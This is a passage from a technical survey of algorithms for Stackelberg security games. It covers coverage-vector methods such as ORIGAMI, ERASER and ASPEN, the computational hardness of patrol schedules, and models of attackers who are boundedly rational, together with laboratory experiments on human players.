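Yin and Tambe's method, HUNTER, took 17.7 seconds on average with 50 types and five actions, while neither DOBSS nor HBGS finished within an hour. With 200 types, HUNTER took 19 minutes. Yin and Tambe used different optimisation software from Jain and colleagues and got different times for the two older methods, so the ranking of those two depends partly on the solver. HUNTER's lead over both is far too large for the solver to explain.

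Much of the gain comes from better estimates of what is still achievable once some choices are fixed. The estimates in DOBSS are poor because its constraints use a large constant *M*. If the solver sets two of the binary variables to 1/2, the right-hand side of each of their constraints is *M*/2, which may still be too large to restrict anything.

Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues (2016), in *Novel formulations for general and security Stackelberg games*, removed the constant. Their program in effect combines one copy of Conitzer and Korzhyk's program for each type, ties every copy to the same *x*, and adds a binary variable for each response. Relaxing the binary variables lets the leader send each type his own recommendations, as if she could recognise him on arrival, so the estimate still overstates her payoff, but by less. In the two-target example the estimate is 0.56, against a true optimum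 of 0.507. Across 270 random games, the average overstatement was 7.6%, compared with 31.9% for DOBSS. Each step takes longer because the program is larger. Overall, it was about as fast as DOBSS on games with evenly spread payoffs, and faster when a tenth of the payoffs could be much larger than the rest. *Novel valid inequalities and branch-and-price for Stackelberg security games* adds further constraints to tighten such programs.

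All these methods take the types' payoffs and probabilities as given. Letchford and colleagues showed that a leader who faces a single type can learn her best commitment through repeated play, provided the follower does not try to mislead her. She tries different commitments and uses his responses to locate the borders between the regions in which he prefers each action. The multiple-LP method then gives her best commitment. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) considers learning with several types. The leader knows each type's payoffs but not which types she faces, and she learns from the types or actions she observes after each round.

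## How are patrols computed when there are too many to list?

DOBSS and its successors need a variable for every leader action, so they work only when there are few enough actions to list. In a security game, an action is a complete assignment of units to targets. The dog teams at Los Angeles airport had roughly 800 possible assignments, which is manageable. Ten units and 100 targets give 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> assignments, and 30 units and 300 targets give about 10<sup>41</sup>. When Kiekintveld and colleagues tested DOBSS with five units, it took almost five minutes on games with 20 targets and ran out of memory on larger ones.

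Most of the list of possible patrols is redundant, because the expected payoffs depend only on each target's coverage probability, the chance that it is protected. If two units guard four targets, for example, tossing a coin between the first two and the last two gives each side the same expected payoff as picking one of the six possible pairs at random, since each target is protected half the time either way. Kiekintveld and colleagues therefore let the defender choose the coverage probabilities directly, as a coverage vector with one entry per target. With 30 units and 300 targets, she chooses 300 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 30.

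### One guard and three targets

Here is a small game with one guard. Both sides get 0 if the guard is at the target the attacker strikes.

| Target | Attacker's gain if unguarded | Defender's loss if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the guard always stands at Target 2, where the defender has the most to lose, the attacker strikes Target 1 and the defender loses 2. If the defender splits the guard's time equally, the attacker still prefers Target 1 and the defender loses 4/3 on average.

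ORIGAMI, an algorithm by Kiekintveld and colleagues, finds the best way to split the guard's time among targets. It covers the target most attractive to the attacker until the next one is equally attractive, then covers both so that they stay equal, and keeps adding targets in this way until the time runs out.

| Step | Coverage of 1, 2, 3 | Attacker expects at 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 5, 2 |
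| Cover Target 1 until it matches Target 2 | 1/2, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 2 |
| Cover both until the guard is used up | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 3.33, 3.33, 2 |

Half of the guard's time is left for the last step. Coverage lowers the attacker's payoff twice as fast at Target 1 as at Target 2, so to keep the two equally attractive, the remaining time is split into 1/6 for Target 1 and 1/3 for Target 2. Making Target 3 equally attractive as well would take coverage of 0.8 at Target 1 and 0.6 at Target 2, which requires 1.4 guards, and there is only one.

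The attacker is now indifferent between Targets 1 and 2. The defender expects to lose 2/3 if he strikes Target 1 and 5.33 if he strikes Target 2, so in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium he strikes Target 1. She can make him strictly prefer Target 1 by changing the coverage probabilities to 0.66 and 0.34, which raises her expected loss only to 0.68.

ORIGAMI computes coverage without using the defender's losses, which matter only for choosing among the tied targets at the end. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that the resulting coverage is optimal whenever protection helps the defender and hurts the attacker at every target. Coverage on a target the attacker would not strike is wasted. Adding a target to the tie cannot hurt the defender, because the tie rule has the attacker pick the tied target that is best for the defender. ORIGAMI ties as many targets as possible and gives them the highest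 possible coverage.

The procedure can also stop before the guards run out. If the attacker gained 6 from Target 1 even when caught, perhaps because he wants publicity, Target 1 would remain more attractive than Target 2 even under permanent coverage, and he would strike it wherever the defender placed her other guards.

### ERASER

ERASER, from the same paper, drops the assumption that protection always helps one side and hurts the other. It is a mixed-integer linear program built like DOBSS, but with coverage probabilities in place of probabilities of whole assignments. With *m* units, it solves

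$$\max d \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t a_t = 1,\quad \sum_t c_t \le m,\quad 0 \le c_t \le 1,$$

$$d - U_d(c,t) \le (1-a_t)Z, \qquad 0 \le k - U_a(c,t) \le (1-a_t)Z \quad\text{for every target } t.$$

The binary variable $a_t$ is 1 for the attacked target, and the constant *Z* serves the same purpose as *M* in DOBSS. At that target, the last two constraints make *d* equal the defender's expected payoff and *k* equal the attacker's, which is the highest he can get at any target.

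ERASER took 0.002 seconds on the 20-target games. It solved games with 3,000 targets and 25 units in 13.3 minutes, although such games have more than 10<sup>60</sup> assignments. ORIGAMI solved them in seconds, and in a single trial it solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 units in 1.51 hours. These games had random payoffs, which can make an algorithm look faster than it would be on other games. That matters little for ORIGAMI, which needs at most one step per target whatever the payoffs are.

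Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, avoid ERASER's binary variables by solving one small linear program per target, as in the multiple-LP method. In the three-target game, the program for Target 1 gives a loss of 2/3, the program for Target 2 gives a loss of 5.33, and the program for Target 3 has no solution.

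### From coverage to rosters

The defender cannot post a fraction of a guard, so she still has to turn her coverage probabilities into a random choice among actual rosters. With one guard, each target's coverage probability is already the probability of posting the guard there. With two guards in the same game, ORIGAMI gives coverage of 0.875, 0.75 and 0.375, which she must convert into probabilities over pairs of targets.

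When any guard can protect any target, a simple method works. It lays the three probabilities end to end along a line of length 2, draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1, and sends the guards to the targets whose stretches contain the points *U* and *U* + 1. No stretch is longer than 1, so the guards never end up at the same target.

| Value of *U* | Roster | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.625 | Targets 1 and 2 | 62.5% |
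| 0.625 to 0.875 | Targets 1 and 3 | 25% |
| 0.875 to 1 | Targets 2 and 3 | 12.5% |

Target 1 appears in the first two rosters, which have a total probability of 0.875, as required.

Units may also differ, as when one dog team can work in any terminal and another in only two. The defender then computes a table with the probability that each unit goes to each target, where no row or column adds up to more than 1. A theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann shows that any such table is a weighted average of rosters, which are tables of zeros and ones. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr use this theorem to find the rosters in polynomial time.

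This breaks down when a unit covers several targets in one tour. Suppose there are two flights out, A and B, and two flights back, X and Y. The first marshal can fly A and X or B and Y, and the second can fly A and Y or B and X. If each picks one of his tours with probability 1/2, every flight gets 1/2 from each marshal, which adds up to full protection. But the two tours always share one flight and leave another empty, so the marshals cover only three of the four flights and the average coverage is 0.75.

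Kiekintveld and colleagues had extended ERASER to tours and different types of unit in a program called ERASER-C. They warned that it could return impossible coverage if the pairs of flights formed an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of flights. The example above has no odd cycle, but the program would still accept the impossible coverage because the two marshals have different tours open to them.

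Jain, Kardeş and colleagues show how much the error can matter in *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*. In their example, five flights form a ring, each tour covers two neighbouring flights, and at most one marshal may board each flight. Three marshals are available, but only two can fly at once, so one flight always has no marshal. The best coverage is 0.8 on every flight, whereas ERASER-C returns 1. With a payoff of 1 for a protected flight and −5 for an unprotected one, ERASER-C computes an expected payoff of 1 for the defender, who can expect only −0.2.

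### Where the problem becomes hard

No cleverer program is likely to repair this in general. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr sorted the problem by the number of targets in a schedule and by whether the units are interchangeable:

| Targets per schedule | Interchangeable units | Different units |
|---|---|---|
| One | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Two, each an outbound and a return flight | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
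| Any two | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The NP-hard cases remain NP-hard even in zero-sum games, so the difficulty comes from the tours, not from predicting the attacker. For example, 10 identical units might guard 30 targets, with each unit able to cover any one triple from a given list. The defender can protect every target at once only if the list contains 10 triples that do not overlap. Deciding whether it does is a classic NP-hard problem, and a fast method for finding the best patrol would also solve it.

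As with Bayesian games, this hardness result applies to the worst case, so a method may still be fast on the games that security forces face.

### Adding rosters only when they help

With 100 flights, tours of three flights and 10 marshals, there are up to 100,000 tours and about 3 × 10<sup>43</sup> rosters. But the linear program for a given target always has an optimal solution that uses at most one roster per target, so 100 rosters are enough. Strategy generation looks for those rosters without listing the rest.

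ASPEN, an algorithm by Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, does this for arbitrary schedules. It starts with a few rosters and finds the best mix of them. That solution also gives each target a weight, which measures how much the defender would gain from a little more coverage there. A second program then searches all possible rosters for the one whose targets have the highest total weight. If adding that roster would improve the mix, ASPEN adds it and solves again. Otherwise no missing roster would help, and the mix is optimal for the full game.

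In the five-flight ring, suppose ASPEN starts with a roster that leaves flight 5 empty. The attacker strikes flight 5 and the defender gets −5. If ASPEN adds a roster that covers flight 5 but leaves flight 4 empty, and the defender uses each roster half the time, she gets −2. A third roster, which leaves flight 3 empty, raises her payoff to −1, a fourth to −0.5 and a fifth to −0.2. Adding any other roster would not improve her payoff.

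To find the next roster, ASPEN treats marshals as a flow through a network. Each tour is a path from a source to a sink, weighted by the values the current linear program assigns to its flights, and the flow with the lowest total weight is the best roster. This search is still computationally hard because two marshals cannot take the same flight, so their paths cannot be chosen independently. When units are interchangeable and each schedule covers two targets, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr show this by reducing the search to a variant of the matching problem, which pairs up items for the greatest total value.

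ASPEN also has to find which target the attacker will strike. It first solves an easier game in which each unit may spread its coverage freely over the targets. For each target, this gives an upper bound on the defender's payoff if the attacker strikes there. ASPEN then examines the targets in order of that bound, highest first, and stops once it has a solution at least as good as the next bound.

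A ranger patrolling a grid on foot or by car, who can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells, has up to five options at each step and so up to 390,625 routes in eight steps. Two rangers have up to the square of that number. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) uses the double oracle method for zero-sum games of this kind. The method solves a small version of the game, finds each side's best response among all its possible strategies, adds these responses to the game, and repeats until neither side can improve.

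The defender's best response comes from a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for each combination of unit, place and time step. Its constraints require each unit to start and end at a home base, move only between neighbouring places, and spend a minimum time at a target before it counts as protected. The attacker's best response is simply to pick the targets with the highest value after allowing for the chance of protection.

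In some games the attacker also has too many strategies to list. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* describes one in which he travels through a street network from an entry point to a target and fails if his route passes a unit. For units that have to work together, *Efficiently Solving Joint Activity Based Security Games* builds each unit's route by solving a travelling salesman problem, which means finding the shortest tour through a set of stops, and repeatedly adjusts the units' rewards so that their routes complement each other.

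### When a small shift is impossible

Schedules also weaken the usual defence of the tie rule, which is that the defender can break the tie by taking a little coverage from the target she wants attacked. With single-target schedules, she can do this without changing the coverage of other targets. But a marshal on a round trip protects both flights, so reducing coverage of one can also reduce coverage of the other.

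Guo and colleagues built an example with four targets and one unit. The following payoffs and patrols produce the same results as theirs. At Targets A, C and D the attacker gets 3 if there is no guard and −3 if there is, and the defender loses 1 if there is no guard. At Target B he gets 2 or −1, and she loses 1/2. She loses nothing at a guarded target. There are four patrols:

| Patrol | Targets covered |
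|---|---|
| 1 | A and B |
| 2 | C |
| 3 | D |
| 4 | B, C and D |

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender uses each of the first three patrols a third of the time. Every target then has coverage 1/3, and the attacker's expected payoff is 1 at each of them. Under the tie rule, he attacks B, where the defender's expected payoff is −1/3.

No adjustment makes B strictly best for him. If she runs patrol 1 less often, B becomes more attractive, but A becomes more attractive twice as fast. If she runs it more often, she has to cut patrols 2 and 3, which exposes C or D. Patrol 4 could protect both C and D, but it also covers B. If she stays close to the equilibrium, she can get at most about −2/3, with the attacker at A. She does better with a quite different mix, using patrols 1 and 4 about half the time each, with slightly more of patrol 4. This makes A strictly best for him and gives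 her almost −1/2.

Guo and colleagues propose ranking commitments by the payoff each guarantees the defender. This guarantee is the best payoff she can secure by playing strategies arbitrarily close to the commitment, assuming the attacker breaks ties against her. The inducible Stackelberg equilibrium is the commitment with the highest guarantee, which here is the even split between patrols 1 and 4. A target is inducible if some mixed strategy makes it the attacker's only best response. If two targets have the same attacker payoffs and lie on exactly the same patrols, he can never prefer one to the other, so neither is inducible. The calculation then assumes that he attacks whichever is worse for her.

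Such an equilibrium always exists, and finding it takes only polynomially more work than finding the strong one. In some games the strong equilibrium's guarantee is arbitrarily worse. The defender can then lose more than her computed payoff suggests, and if she budgets from that payoff, she may buy too few guards or the wrong kind. This problem does not arise if a unit may always skip part of its tour and the target she wants attacked has some coverage that can be removed.

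When several commitments are equally good against a perfectly rational attacker, the method in *Equilibrium Refinement in Security Games* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) chooses the one that best protects the remaining targets, in case he attacks one of them instead. In experiments on games with arbitrary schedules, the number of calls to the method's main subroutine grew on average with the square of the number of targets, far more slowly than the number of rosters.

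### Realistic test games

Researchers can reconstruct patrol routes from maps, but security agencies do not publish how much they value each target. Most tests of these algorithms have therefore used random payoffs. GUARD instead builds games from open data. Its wildlife games use GPS tracks of six elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, and its city games use census counts and the locations of hospitals, police stations, power lines and other infrastructure in New York.

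Krever and colleagues prove that random games are too easy for the defender. Among many targets with random values, there is usually one that the attacker values highly and whose loss would hurt the defender little. She needs only enough coverage elsewhere to make that target his best choice. If the schedules are similar in size and there are enough of them, a single unit, used only rarely, keeps her expected loss to the order of 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of targets.

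They then solved two general-sum games in which a patrol can cover several targets. The Lobéké game has 10 targets and three ranger bases, and the Manhattan Chinatown game has 23 targets and five police stations. For comparison, they randomised the target values, or both the values and the schedules.

| Game | Payoffs and schedules | Defender's payoff | Time (seconds) | Size of the defender's mix |
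|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobéké | Realistic | −0.207 | 0.46 | 9 |
| Lobéké | Random values | −0.253 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| Lobéké | Random values and schedules | −0.270 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Chinatown | Realistic | −0.408 | 838 | 14 |
| Chinatown | Random values | −0.013 | 116 | 1 |
| Chinatown | Random values and schedules | −0.032 | 1.57 | 1 |

The last column gives the average number of strategies the defender mixes in the random games. In both places she needs almost no randomisation in these games, although the model's purpose is to compute how she should randomise. In Chinatown the random games also make her look far safer than she is, while in Lobéké she does slightly worse with random values. A researcher who timed a solver on fully random games would have expected an answer for Chinatown in under two seconds instead of 14 minutes.

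When the games were zero-sum, the double oracle method and other iterative algorithms generally converged faster on realistic games than on random ones.

The Chinatown game takes 838 seconds to solve with schedules, but only 0.03 seconds when each patrol covers a single target. The slow version writes out every combination of patrols and applies the multiple-LP method, so strategy generation might well be faster. Even GUARD's own games stop at nine time steps, because the number of routes grows too quickly beyond that.

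In 2026, Sinha used the Lobéké data to test solvers for games with risk-averse players. A risk-averse attacker may strictly prefer to randomise, so solving one program per target no longer works, and even an approximate solution is NP-hard to find. Sinha compared an exact program with a gradient method, which improves a commitment in small steps, and gave each an hour per game. On synthetic games, they reached similar payoffs at small and medium sizes, and neither was consistently better on the largest.

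## What if the attacker observes poorly or does not pick the best target?

The patrol calculations so far assume that the attacker knows every coverage probability and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff for him, and that the defender knows his payoffs well enough to predict that choice. If the attacker has not watched the patrols, the defender's best plan often stays the same. But if he watches carefully and makes small mistakes in choosing a target, the defender can lose several times what she expected with that plan.

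### An attacker who has not watched

An attacker who does no surveillance in effect chooses at the same time as the defender, so the Nash equilibrium applies. The defender's Nash strategy can differ from the Stackelberg strategy, as in Conitzer's two-by-two game, so a police chief who cannot tell whether anyone is watching seems to need two plans.

In security games, a defender who is unsure whether the attacker can observe her strategy often doesn't have to choose between a Stackelberg plan and a Nash plan. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that every strong Stackelberg plan for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium plan, as long as the attacker strikes only one target and a unit that can cover a set of targets in one tour can also cover any part of that set.

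The three-target game meets both conditions. Its Stackelberg plan covers Target 1 two-thirds of the time and Target 2 one-third. If the attacker cannot observe the plan, he strikes Target 1 with probability 0.8 and Target 2 with probability 0.2 in equilibrium. The guard is equally useful at either target, since 0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8. The defender's equilibrium plan is the same as her Stackelberg plan, but her expected loss rises from 0.67 to 1.6 because she can no longer induce the attacker to choose Target 1.

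The proof starts with the simultaneous game, where the defender cannot influence the attack. She therefore cares only about how much coverage helps at each target, weighted by the chance that the attacker strikes it. Korzhyk and colleagues make the game zero-sum by replacing her payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, and they rescale the attack probabilities to compensate. In the three-target game, the attacker's 80–20 split becomes one-third and two-thirds. The defender still ranks her coverage plans as before, so her equilibrium plans are the same in both games. In a zero-sum game, those plans minimize the attacker's best payoff, and *E*\* is that minimum.

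Suppose that a Stackelberg plan left the attacker with more than *E*\*. The defender could take a plan that holds him to *E*\* and remove a little coverage from the targets he favours under the Stackelberg plan, until each is worth slightly more than *E*\* to him. He would still favour those targets, but they would be worth less to him than under the Stackelberg plan. They must therefore have more coverage than under that plan, so the defender would do better whichever one he attacked. That contradicts the assumption that the Stackelberg plan was her best commitment.

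The defender can remove coverage from chosen targets only if its units can skip part of a tour. The dog teams at Los Angeles airport can do this, but air marshals have to fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues consider whether a marshal could fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but he would have to commit to ignoring a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe that he would.

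They give an example in which the plans differ. One unit can protect either Targets 1 and 2 or Targets 3 and 4.

| | Defender, if protected | Defender, if unprotected | Attacker, if protected | Attacker, if unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Target 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| Targets 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose Target 1. If he is watching, she covers the first pair half the time, because any more coverage would make Target 2 the better choice for him. Her expected payoff is 9.5. If he is not watching, she gains nothing by limiting her coverage, so in equilibrium she always covers the first pair, he attacks Target 2, and she gets −2.

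Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game in which the defender commits without knowing whether the attacker will see her coverage probabilities. He sees them with probability $p_{obs}$ and responds to the plan he has seen, or otherwise to the plan he expects. At $p_{obs}=1$ this is the Stackelberg game, and at $p_{obs}=0$ it is the simultaneous one. A plan that solves both games is also an equilibrium plan for every value in between, so at the airport the defender does not need to estimate $p_{obs}$.

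In the four-target example, the defender needs only a rough idea of how likely the attacker is to be watching. If she switches from half-time to full-time coverage of the first pair, she gains 0.5 if he is not watching and loses 11.5 if he is. The Stackelberg plan therefore remains an equilibrium plan as long as he watches at least one time in 24. In other games the solution may match neither plan, and it is hard to compute because the defender can choose from infinitely many probability distributions.

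Korzhyk and colleagues also measured how often the Stackelberg plan was not a Nash plan, using 1,000 random ten-target games for each setting. With one attack and tours of two or three targets, this happened in fewer than 6% of games, and the figure fell to zero as they added more tours. Random payoffs and tours may be a poor guide to real ones, as Krever and colleagues showed with games built from open data. Still, the result suggests that air marshals, who have many short tours to choose from, lose little by planning for a watchful attacker.

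Several simultaneous attacks are a more serious problem, even when each unit covers only one target. In one of the paper's examples, the defender has one guard for three targets, and the attacker strikes two of them. She loses 11 if he strikes the most sensitive target while it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. At each of the other two, she loses 3 if the target is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the attacker watches her patrols before striking, she guards the sensitive target two-thirds of the time, purely to deter him. He then strikes the other two, and she loses 5 on average. If he doesn't watch, guarding the sensitive target can't deter him and saves only 1, so in equilibrium she never guards it. He always strikes it, and her total loss averages 12.5.

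### An attacker who has watched a little

Most surveillance probably falls between perfect and none. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) introduces COBRA, a method that accounts for anchoring. People with little information tend to start by assuming that all possibilities are equally likely, and then adjust too little. An anchored attacker's estimate of the coverage is a weighted average of an even split and the true probabilities.

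If the attacker in the three-target game gives the even split a weight of 25%, he underestimates the coverage of Target 1. The defender can then raise that coverage from 67% to 74% and still draw the attack there, which cuts her loss from 0.67 to 0.52. She risks a much larger loss for this small gain, because if he saw the coverage accurately, he strikes Target 2, which now has a guard only 26% of the time, and she loses 5.93.

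### An attacker who makes mistakes

Quantal response is the standard model of a person who usually, but not always, picks the better option. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought it into game theory in 1995. The probability that the attacker strikes target *t* is

$$q_t = \frac{e^{\lambda U_a(c,t)}}{\sum_{s} e^{\lambda U_a(c,s)}},$$

where $U_a(c,t)$ is his expected payoff there and λ measures his sensitivity to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he approaches a perfect best response. At λ = 1, a target worth one point more than another attracts about 2.7 times as many attacks.

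Here is the three-target game at λ = 1, with the Stackelberg coverage:

| Target | Attacker's expected payoff | Probability of attack | Defender's loss if he strikes there | Contribution to her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.44 | 5.33 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |

The defender's expected loss is about 2.8, four times the 0.67 she computed. Nearly all of the increase comes from the tie between Targets 1 and 2, which the Stackelberg solution breaks in her favour, whereas the quantal attacker chooses each target equally often. Careless attacks on Target 3 account for almost none of it. Moving 1% of the coverage from Target 1 to Target 2 is enough to make a perfect attacker choose Target 1, but here it only reduces the loss to about 2.65.

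The problem remains even when the attacker is more accurate. The tie is exact, so he chooses each tied target with equal probability however sensitive he is, and the loss approaches 3 as λ grows. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, prove more generally that against a nearly perfect quantal attacker, the exact Stackelberg plan earns the average of the defender's payoffs at the tied targets, while the Stackelberg calculation uses the highest. Bulinski and colleagues showed that mixed optimal commitments are almost always unstable, so the calculation should often overstate the defender's payoff.

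Rahman and colleagues studied computer networks in which the defender plants decoys. Real networks have many ties because they contain many interchangeable machines, such as three servers with the same software flaw. In one of the study's two scoring systems, the Stackelberg plan made nine targets equally attractive to the attacker, and the plan's computed value was about 17 points too high.

### What caution costs

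The defender can instead plan for the attacker's mistakes. The most direct of several ways is to maximise her expected payoff against the quantal attacker. The BRQR (best response to quantal response) program does this. Its objective can have several local peaks, so the solver searches uphill from many random starting points.

COBRA can also guard against the attacker's mistakes. Like Gan and colleagues' robust commitment, it considers every choice that gives the attacker a payoff within a fixed margin, ε, of the best available, and plans for the one that hurts the defender most. It does not protect against mistakes larger than ε.

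MATCH, which Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed in 2012, replaces this cutoff with a sliding limit. If the attacker's best target is *q*, then for every other target *t* that lacks full-time protection

$$U_d(c,q) - U_d(c,t) \;\le\; \beta\,\bigl(U_a(c,q) - U_a(c,t)\bigr).$$

With β = 1, if the attacker loses half a point by making a mistake, the defender loses at most half a point as a result. A very large β gives the strong Stackelberg plan, and β = 0 gives the maximin plan, which ignores the attacker's payoffs and minimises the defender's loss at whichever target is worst for her.

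In the three-target game, these methods give the following plans. None of them covers Target 3.

| Plan | Coverage of Targets 1 and 2 | Loss against a perfect attacker | Loss against a quantal attacker, λ = 1 | Loss if he picks the worst target for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.77 | 5.33 |
| COBRA, ε = 2.5, no anchoring | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 4.00 |
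| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.48, 0.52 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 3.84 |
| BRQR, λ = 1 | 0.46, 0.54 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 3.68 |
| Maximin | 0.20, 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The three middle plans are nearly the same. Each lowers the defender's payoff by about 0.4 against a perfect attacker and raises it by about 1.6 against a quantal one, so she should prefer them unless she is at least 80% sure that the attacker never errs and always breaks ties in her favor. Maximin does worse than they do against either attacker, and makes sense only if the attacker wants to hurt her and doesn't care about his own gains.

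Rahman and colleagues describe planning for a quantal attacker as insurance. They compared it with Stackelberg planning in simulations where the defender had the wrong value of λ or assumed the wrong kind of decision rule for the attacker. The quantal plan gave the defender a better result in all 144 of these scenarios and all 25 settings of the game's parameters, with gains of 46% to 175%. The simulations involved no human participants, and real intruders may make different errors from the ones assumed.

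They also found that a moderately confused attacker does the most damage. The same is true in the three-target game. If the defender knows λ and plans for it, she loses 1.0 to an attacker who chooses at random, about 1.5 at λ = 0.25, and 0.67 in the limit of perfect accuracy. The attacker at λ = 0.25 is too erratic to steer but still accurate enough to favour targets with high payoffs for him.

### What people did in experiments

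Laboratory tests of these plans mostly use a game called *The Guards and the Treasure*, modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. The player sees eight gates, three of which have guards, and picks one to open. For each gate, the screen shows the chance of a guard, the reward if it is unguarded and the penalty if it is guarded. In one example, Gate 1 has a 59% chance of a guard, a reward of 8 points and a penalty of 3, so opening it is worth about 1.5 points on average.

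In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They tested ten guard plans on each of seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 players per combination. Players earned 50 cents plus a cent per point, and learned their results only at the end so that success or failure in one round would not affect the next.

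The quantal plans earned the defender significantly more than maximin on all seven sets of payoffs, more than DOBSS (which assumes a perfect attacker) on six, and more than COBRA on five. They also beat most plans built on prospect theory, a psychological model in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. Maximin usually had the best worst-case result, and DOBSS's was among the lowest.

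Yang and colleagues also found a pattern in the players' errors that quantal response misses. In a follow-up with four new sets of payoffs, people were drawn to the least protected gate. With two of those sets, that gate carried a large penalty for the defender, and more than 10% of players chose it under the ordinary quantal plans. When Yang and colleagues added a term for this attraction, the new plan covered the gate more heavily, nobody chose it, and the defender did significantly better.

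Pita and colleagues then tested MATCH against BRQR with 363 players, 8,823 games and 104 sets of payoffs, many more than earlier studies used. MATCH did at least as well on over 90% of the payoff sets, even though they had tuned BRQR and had set MATCH's β to 1 without tuning it. This seemed to show that a defender should protect herself against the attacker's errors in general instead of trying to predict them.

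Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, reversed that conclusion with a better model, called subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR. It assumes that people do not compute expected values at all but add up the numbers on the screen:

$$q_t = \frac{e^{w_1c_t+w_2R_t+w_3P_t}}{\sum_s e^{w_1c_s+w_2R_s+w_3P_s}},$$

where $c_t$ is the coverage, $R_t$ the attacker's reward and $P_t$ his penalty, written as a negative number. They fitted the weights to the choices of 33 people in ten games and got −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. With these weights, ten percentage points of extra coverage deter an attacker as much as removing 2.7 points of reward. On 100 other sets of payoffs, a statistical test found SUQR's predictions consistent with the players' choices in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

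The defender's plan can depend heavily on which of the two models is used. With the Stackelberg coverage in the three-target game, SUQR with these weights predicts that 88% of attacks fall on the unguarded Target 3, while quantal response at λ = 1 predicts 12%. The 88% is not a forecast, because the weights come from games with different payoffs and more targets.

Nguyen and colleagues compared MATCH with a plan built on SUQR, using 22 sets of payoffs chosen so that the two methods recommended clearly different coverage. The table shows the number of sets on which one plan did significantly better than the other.

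| Players | Game | SUQR plan better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 targets, 3 guards | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 targets, 3 guards | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers | 24 targets, 9 guards | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, refitted weights | 24 targets, 9 guards | 11 | 10 | 1 |

SUQR's lead over MATCH depended partly on MATCH being untuned. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same subjective utility function and a fitted β, the SUQR plan won on five sets and lost on three.

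The 27 experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They were somewhat more accurate than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but still far from perfect. A one-point advantage made the experts 2.5 times as likely to choose a gate, and the workers 2.2 times. The SUQR plan earned more than DOBSS on all 22 sets of payoffs, significantly so on 19.

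That is good evidence that people err even when they have all the numbers and relevant training, but weaker evidence about the errors of real attackers. A player has to open one of the gates, whereas a terrorist or thief can choose not to attack. Players risk cents, while an attacker may risk his life and has months to decide. Pita and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues also excluded people who failed to pick an obviously best gate in two check games, which removes careless players. Most importantly, the screen showed players the exact coverage and payoffs, whereas real attackers have to estimate the coverage and have payoffs that depend on their own preferences.

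The ranking of these methods is also much less certain than the finding that planning for a perfect attacker does badly against people. Each new method beat the previous one in tests run by its own designers, and Milind Tambe co-authored all three studies. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, a later paper on a different setting, compared models of people who commit crimes when a chance arises. It found that people did weigh probabilities in a non-linear way, but not in the way that prospect theory describes, and that combinations of prospect theory and SUQR performed better still.

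### When the defender does not know the payoffs

The defender may also be wrong about what the attacker wants. In the three-target game, suppose an unguarded Target 2 is worth 6 to him rather than 5. The Stackelberg plan then makes Target 2 strictly his best choice, and she loses 5.33.

If she knows only that the value lies between 4 and 6, she can plan for 6. She covers Target 1 62.5% of the time and Target 2 37.5%, and he strikes Target 1 for any value in the range. Her loss is 0.75, only 0.08 more than in the original plan. The loss grows as the range widens, and if she knows nothing about his payoffs, the best she can guarantee is the maximin loss of 1.6.

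Planning for the worst case can be a mistake if one possible attacker is bad for her whatever she does. In this invented example, she has to choose between two plans:

| | Payoff against attacker 1 | Payoff against attacker 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | −10 | −1 | 1 |
| Plan B | −9 | −6 | 5 |

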